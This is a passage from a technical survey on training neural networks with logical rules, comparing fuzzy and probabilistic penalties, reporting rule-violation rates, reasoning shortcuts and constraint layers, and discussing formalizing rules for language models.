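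Systems based on probability compute the probability of a formula by adding up the probabilities of the possible worlds where it holds. A possible world is one way of making each basic statement true or false. *From statistical relational to neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* (Marra, Dumančić and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a burglar alarm. A burglary has probability 0.1 and an earthquake 0.05, and either one sets off the alarm, so the alarm rings with probability 0.145. If it rings, Mary hears it with probability 0.3 and John with 0.6, and each calls if they hear it.

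The probability that both call is 0.145 × 0.3 × 0.6, or about 0.026. A fuzzy system with the product t-norm would multiply the truth of "Mary calls" (0.0435) by the truth of "John calls" (0.087) to get 0.0038, which is about seven times too small because the calculation counts the alarm twice. "A if and only if A" went wrong for the same reason. When a statement appears more than once, fuzzy logic does not account for the fact that it is the same statement.

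DeepProbLog is a programming language in which neural networks supply the basic probabilities. Semantic Loss penalizes a network more when its outputs are less likely to satisfy a formula. In both, the number of possible worlds doubles with every additional statement. Compiling the formulas into a more compact form first reduces this difficulty but doesn't remove it.

Treating outputs as probabilities also does not stop a model from satisfying a rule by lowering the values of its premises. In the example rule, each predicate appears only once, so if the three outputs are independent probabilities, the chance of a violation is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. This equals the product penalty and has the same derivatives. Van Krieken and colleagues suspect that many of the practical problems they found also affect Semantic Loss.

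### Rules with learned weights

In the original method, someone also has to set the weight of each rule. In *Integrating Learning and Reasoning with Deep Logic Models*, Marra, Giannini and colleagues (2019) train these weights along with the network. In a Deep Logic Model, a neural network produces initial outputs, and a second layer adjusts them, balancing how close they stay to the initial outputs against how well they satisfy the rules.

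Suppose the network again returns 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the second layer uses the Łukasiewicz penalty and measures closeness by half the squared distance, and the rule has a weight of 0.1. The adjusted outputs are then 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and the violation falls from 0.4 to 0.1. The violation disappears at a weight of about 0.133 or more. The layer still lowers each premise by as much as it raises the conclusion.

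During training, a rule's weight rises if the labelled data satisfy the rule better than the model's outputs do, and falls if the data satisfy it less well. The weight can become negative. This gives some protection against bad rules, but it can also weaken a good rule if the data contain many errors, which matters if the rule is a requirement and not just a hint.

Diligenti, Giannini and colleagues (2021), in *A Constraint-Based Approach to Learning and Reasoning*, place this model between two others from the same group, semantic-based regularization and Relational Neural Machines. Semantic-based regularization uses fixed weights and assumes that the rules are correct and must hold exactly, though it enforces them only through penalties. Relational Neural Machines combine a neural network with a Markov logic network, in which each rule multiplies the probability of the worlds that satisfy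 it. If a rule has weight 2, a world that satisfies it in one more case is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable, other things being equal.

According to Diligenti and colleagues, Relational Neural Machines match ordinary deep learning when there are only labels, and Markov logic when there are only symbols. Exact calculation is intractable, so the machines rely on approximation. The 2024 survey classes semantic-based regularization as fuzzy, Deep Logic Models as both fuzzy and probabilistic, and Relational Neural Machines as probabilistic. Gori's group has thus moved some way from fuzzy logic towards the probabilistic methods of its rivals. Of the 22 systems in the survey's table, twelve use probability without fuzzy logic and nine use fuzzy logic without probability.

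### Checking new rules

Trained functions can also be used to test a rule that was not used in training. The program translates the new rule in the same way and calculates its penalty on a sample of data. If the penalty is close to zero, the rule holds for that sample. In *Support constraint machines*, Gori and Melacci (2011) demonstrated this for first-order logic, which includes "for all" and "there exists". They compared this kind of test to how Prolog, a logic programming language, answers queries.

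This kind of inference differs from formal deduction. With 30 predicates there are over a billion combinations of true and false, and proving that one rule follows from others may require ruling out a counterexample in each of them. A sample of a thousand papers contains at most a thousand combinations. Gori and Melacci (2013), in *Constraint Verification With Kernel Machines*, argue that using data in this way can break the complexity barriers of formal checking. Checking fewer combinations gives a weaker conclusion, because a rule may pass only because no paper in the sample breaks it, or because the learned functions are wrong about the papers that do.

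Deduction can still simplify the problem before training. Giannini and Maggini prove that, for hard constraints, removing a rule that follows from the others in Łukasiewicz logic does not change the best solution. A rule can also be unnecessary for a particular set of data without following from the others.

Deduction becomes less reliable with soft rules. Suppose a machine has learned "if A then B" and "if B then C". If it obeys both fully, the truth values satisfy a ≤ b ≤ c, so it also obeys "if A then C". But if it violates each rule by 0.05, it can violate "if A then C" by 0.1. In a chain of ten such rules, it can violate the rule linking the first premise to the last conclusion by 0.5.

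## Whether added rules help, and whether trained systems obey them

A rule can make a classifier more accurate even if the classifier often breaks it. A classifier can also follow a rule on every test input and break it on the next one. There are therefore three separate questions: whether rules improve accuracy, whether the trained system follows them, and whether anything guarantees that it will follow them on new inputs. Gori's group mostly measured accuracy.

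### Accuracy

In their 2015 paper, Gnecco and colleagues collected results from ten applications. For eight, they could compare a machine trained with constraints to an ordinary kernel machine trained only on labelled examples. The table shows six of these comparisons.

| Task | Added knowledge | Measure | Labels only | With constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer prognosis | Two rules from a physician | Accuracy | 82.58% | 90.97% |
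| Handwritten digits | Rules about parts of each digit | Accuracy | 89.78% | 92.55% |
| Face recognition | Probabilities add up to one | Accuracy | 58.64% | 60.68% |
| Sorting scientific papers | Logical relations between subjects | F1 | 0.569 | 0.672 |
| Tagging bibliography entries | Logical relations between tags | F1 | 0.140 | 0.155 |
| Protein interactions: whole proteins | Logical rules | AUC | 0.808 | 0.820 |
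| Protein interactions: domains | Logical rules | AUC | 0.605 | 0.937 |
| Protein interactions: residues | Logical rules | AUC | 0.591 | 0.676 |

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the machine finds most of the right labels and assigns few wrong ones. AUC is the chance that the machine ranks a true interaction above a false one, so guessing scores 0.5.

Constraints helped in all eight comparisons. The breast cancer task, from *Learning with Box Kernels* (Melacci and Gori, 2013), was to predict whether a patient would stay free of cancer for at least 24 months. The physician's two rules cut the error rate from 17.42% to 9.03%. The gain for protein domains was larger, but the baseline there was not much better than guessing. The tagging system improved but still performed poorly.

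The group that reported these results was testing its own method. In most of the applications, the machine with constraints also used unlabelled data, which the baseline could not use, so the comparison doesn't separate the value of the rules from the value of the extra data. The gains may also depend on who does the training. In *Learning Efficiently in Semantic Based Regularization*, Diligenti, Gori and Scoca (2016) describe the optimization as challenging and say heuristics and experience are the key to good results. They addressed this by training first on the rules that keep the problem convex.

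An outside test gave smaller gains. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) added penalties modelled on the Siena method to six neural networks that label road users in driving videos. The Łukasiewicz penalty raised the detection score of four networks by 0.9 to 1.4 points out of 100, left one unchanged and lowered one. When the networks had to locate objects more precisely, it raised three scores and lowered three. Each figure is the best result from three penalty weights, so the results slightly overstate the method's benefit.

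Newer work suggests that rules help most when labels are scarce. In *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026) generated artificial tasks in which every correct answer obeys a known set of rules. They trained a network without the rules, then used a solver to replace each forbidden output with the nearest permitted one. This raised accuracy by 6.1 percentage points with 400 training examples but only 1.7 points with 16,000.

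A second network used no rules. It predicted its outputs one after another, taking the earlier ones into account, and gained 9.4 and 3.9 points over the same baseline. A network with this design can learn from the data much of what the rules contain. Buleshnyi and colleagues did not test penalties, so their results bear on Gori's method only indirectly.

### Why a low penalty is no guarantee

Suppose training reduces the average penalty for breaking a rule to 0.001 over 10,000 inputs. The total penalty is then 10, which could mean that the system breaks the rule completely on ten inputs and follows it perfectly on the rest.

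An average penalty of 0.001 could also mean that the final yes-or-no answers break the rule on every input. For the rule "if A then B", the Łukasiewicz penalty is max(0, a − b). If the machine returns a = 0.5005 and b = 0.4995 for every input, the average penalty is 0.001. But if the program reports "yes" for any score above 0.5, it reports A without B on all 10,000 inputs.

*A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) shows that a rule can hold on average but fail on single inputs. The researchers trained a language network so that its loss would fall, on average, from each layer to the next. On test data, the loss after a layer averaged 0.87 of the loss before it, but it fell on only 70.8% of the individual steps.

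Training also doesn't check whether the rules hold on inputs outside the sample. Testing on new inputs helps, but it only bounds the violation rate. If 10,000 new inputs produce no violations, the true rate is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, which still allows up to about 300 violations per million inputs. The bound also assumes that future inputs resemble the test inputs.

### How often trained systems break rules

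The ROAD-R dataset has 22 driving videos, 41 possible labels and 243 rules, such as "a traffic light cannot be red and green at the same time". The rules reduce the possible combinations of labels from about 2.2 trillion to about 5 million. Giunchiglia and colleagues found that all six networks they tested, trained without the rules, broke at least one rule in more than 90% of their predictions, including some that labelled a traffic light both red and green.

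Some violations are omissions rather than contradictions of that kind. Two of the rules require labels to be present, for example at least one road user in each box, and a prediction with no labels breaks only those two. Strict thresholds for reporting a label therefore cause such omissions, and the violation rate reached 99% at the strictest threshold plotted.

Giunchiglia and colleagues tested the Siena-style penalties with all three common t-norms and weights of 1, 10 and 100. They never saw a significant reduction in the number of predictions that broke a rule, even in the networks that became more accurate.

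High accuracy does not show that a model obeys its requirements, either. In *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023), Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues predicted patients' risk of developing diabetes within each period from one to ten years. The risk cannot fall as the period gets longer, but they trained a separate model for each period, with nothing to enforce this requirement across the models. Neural networks and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, gave over 99% of patients at least one prediction that broke it. Random forests, which also combine decision trees, had the fewest violations, affecting around 20% of patients, but were the least accurate at predicting five-year risk.

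ROAD-R is an extreme case, and violation rates depend heavily on the data and the rules. *Constraint-aware Learning of Probabilistic Sequential Models for Multi-Label Classification* (2025) reports that an ordinary network trained without the rules had a violation rate of 0.1% or less on seven of eleven datasets and between 10% and 20% on the other four. A network that predicted its labels in sequence had rates at or near zero on those four, but it broke rules in 3.6% of cases on a dataset where the ordinary network had broken none.

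Penalties can work much better than they did on ROAD-R. In *NASP-T*, Al Machot and Al Machot (2025) trained two language networks to label aviation safety reports, using the penalty max(0, a − b) for rules such as "if there is an engine failure, there is an emergency landing". On 7,077 test reports, rule violations by the smaller network, DistilBERT, fell from 323 to 44 at the highest penalty weight, with almost no change in F1. At the lowest weight, violations rose slightly, to 332. Al Machot and Al Machot also added training examples that fit the rules, so the improvement is not due to the penalty alone.

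The larger network, DeBERTa, reached zero violations at a weight of 0.5, but its F1, averaged over the categories, fell from 0.448 to 0.067. A network breaks such a rule only when it predicts the premise, so a network that no longer recognizes most categories has few chances to violate the rules.

### Obeying the rules with the wrong concepts

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) treats satisfying the rules in this empty way as one of two shortcuts. The risk is particularly high when rules supply most of the training signal and labels are few.

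A system can also take a reasoning shortcut, in which it gives the right answers and follows the rules but has learned the wrong concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives the example of a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose the training data show only whether the car should stop. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights and red lights for pedestrians will still stop whenever it should, so neither its accuracy nor its rule penalty reveals the mistake. If a designer later adds a rule that ambulances may pass red lights, an ambulance using this network will drive at pedestrians because it takes them for red lights.

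More data of the same kind does not help, because the problem is in the rules. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces such shortcuts to symmetries. Suppose a network learns to read digits only from their sums, and every training pair consists of a 1 and a 2, with the total 3. Swapping the two digits leaves the total unchanged, so the network may learn to read 1 as 2 and 2 as 1. Adding a single pair of 1s, with the total 2, would break the symmetry, because the swapped reading gives 4. Labelling some of the digits directly would also break it.

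### Applying the rules after training

Gori's group recognized early that a system trained with rules might not follow them on new data. In *Collective Classification using Semantic Based Regularization*, Sacca’, Diligenti and Gori (2013) wrote that the original method relied on "hoping" that learning would encode the rules in the machine's parameters. They applied the rules at test time as well, and Diligenti, Gori and Saccà (2017) built this into the general theory in *Semantic-based regularization for learning and inference*. The program classifies the test items together and adjusts their outputs to fit the rules, so the result for one item can affect the result for another. Both papers report better results than competing methods. But the rules still act through penalties, so the outputs can still violate them.

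A solver can remove all the violations. In ROAD-R, Giunchiglia and colleagues searched for the permitted combination of labels that changed as few of the network's answers as possible. This problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly, but their solver took at most about a thousandth of a second. Every prediction then obeyed all 243 rules, but every network became slightly less accurate. If a network reports a light as both red and green, removing either label satisfies the rule, so the solver may remove the correct one. When the researchers set a higher penalty for changing reliable labels, no network did worse than it had without the solver.

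Buleshnyi and colleagues found that the nearest correction always helped in their artificial tasks. Their accuracy measure explains part of the difference, because it counts an answer as right only if every output is right. Since every right answer obeys the rules, an answer that broke them was already wrong, and correcting it could not lower the score.

Another drawback of correction after training is that the network never learns to account for it. *Pinet* (2025) warns that performance may drop sharply if a network is trained without constraints and they are applied only in use. For some problems, training without the constraints may not converge.

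### Output layers that cannot break a rule

The alternative is to build the rules into the network's last layer and train with them in place. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such design, the semantic probabilistic layer. It sets the probability of every forbidden combination of outputs to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one.

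Their example is the rule "if the light is green and the road is clear, the car moves forward". Suppose the network gives "green", "clear" and "forward" independent probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Its most likely answer is then the forbidden combination, green and clear but not forward, with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. The layer removes this combination and divides the probabilities of the other seven by their sum, 0.496. The most likely answer becomes green, clear and forward, with probability 0.216/0.496, or about 0.44.

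No input can make this layer break the rule. But it has just changed "stay" to "go" because of a report that the road is clear, and if that report is wrong, the car obeys the rule and hits something. The layer guarantees that its outputs are consistent with the rule, not that any of them is true. For the same reason, a reasoning shortcut can persist even with the layer in place.

These layers also limit the rules a designer can use. The program has to compile the rules into a compact form first, and this can fail. Buleshnyi and colleagues tested one layer for numerical outputs. Its compilation timed out on their denser sets of rules, and it was less accurate than the plain network. A different layer, for yes-or-no outputs, changed accuracy by between −1.6 and +1.0 points, while the solver did better. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) guarantees compliance for every input and trains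 the layer together with the network, but only for affine constraints, which are conditions on weighted sums of the outputs. These include the requirement that probabilities add up to one, but not the product rule for machine learning papers.

Formal verification means trying to prove, without changing the network, that no input in a given region leads to a forbidden output. For a large network, the proof may have to rule out an enormous number of combinations of active and inactive units. The region also needs a mathematical description, which is easy to give for "all sensor readings between these limits" but much harder for "all images that contain a pedestrian", the set that matters for a braking rule.

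### Using violations to detect attacks

Broken rules can also help detect adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier fail. In *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers* (2022), Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues, including Gori, trained classifiers with penalties for breaking rules and had them reject any input whose predicted labels were inconsistent with those rules. For instance, an attacker may alter a photograph of a cat so that the classifier labels it a car but still gives "animal" a high score. The classifier can then reject the photograph because these labels break the rule that cars are not animals.

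The method uses no examples of attacks in training. The classifier must follow the rules on ordinary inputs, or the method would reject too many of them. It works best when the attacker doesn't know the rules, and Melacci and colleagues also designed an attack that takes the rules into account. A layer that cannot break a rule would hide the violations that warn of an attack, unless the program also recorded how much probability the layer removed.

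Melacci and colleagues present their work as a step towards more robust classifiers, a narrower aim than safety. Gori does not appear to have presented the constraint-based method as a route to safe AI, and Gnecco and colleagues justify it as a way for a machine to combine data with knowledge in complex environments. Others make the safety argument, above all Giunchiglia and colleagues in their 2023 manifesto. They want developers to write down requirements before collecting any data and to check the system against them at every stage, as software engineers do. They prefer networks that comply by design to those that have learned from penalties.

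### Rules for language models

All these methods need the requirement written as a formula whose predicates a program can measure. Developers mostly write specifications for large language models in prose, and a requirement such as "be honest" comes with neither a formula nor a program that can reliably detect honesty.

Some researchers have trained language models directly for logical consistency. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) studies models that judge a scenario against individual rules and against the whole set. Reinforcement learning made the two kinds of judgment agree more often, as they should. But one of the two models, Qwen3-8B, then answered "yes" to almost every question about the whole set. Training had changed 81.6% of its judgments on whole sets and only 10.3% of those on single rules. Its greater consistency is therefore weak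 evidence that it learned to combine rules, much as zero violations were weak evidence about DeBERTa.

Others use language models to translate prose into formulas. Bortolotti and colleagues tested this on 18 tasks, comparing the combinations each formula permits with those an expert's formula permits. The best open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, had an average F1 of 0.786. With the best settings, it produced a usable formula for every task, and all but two were equivalent to the expert's. The ROAD-R rules were one of the exceptions. On a harder collection of combinatorial problems, the model's average F1 was only 0.324. The researchers had also given the models the variables and their meanings, so people had already chosen what to measure.

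Mistakes in translation matter more when enforcement is strict. In one task, a formula from Qwen3-8B permitted only 2% of the valid combinations. An output layer built on it can never produce the other 98%, even when the evidence for them is clear. Formulas that permitted too much did less harm, because the network could still learn to avoid most of the invalid answers from the data.

In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026), some of them from Amazon Web Services, call accurate translation into formal language a fundamental challenge. They generate several translations of each text, group the logically equivalent ones, and use the majority version when most agree. They then train a smaller model on the chosen translations. Agreement makes a translation more credible, but one model can misread a text the same way several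 times.

In *interwhen* (2026), a language model turns each rule of a written policy into a formal specification, then writes a checking program and a proof that the program matches the specification. The proof does not show that the specification matches the original prose. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the same point about solvers, that a formula can run without error and still not mean what its author intended.

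In *Soteria* (2026), a language model writes a plan made up of calls to software tools, and an automated verifier checks the plan before anything runs. The plan must meet every tool's preconditions, never get stuck, and obey the policy along every possible path. Because the verifier examines only the plan, the method requires no proof about the network. The method suits a policy such as "never issue a refund without approval", because software can record both the refund and the approval. It cannot show that the message sent to the customer is truthful unless somebody first finds a way to measure truthfulness.
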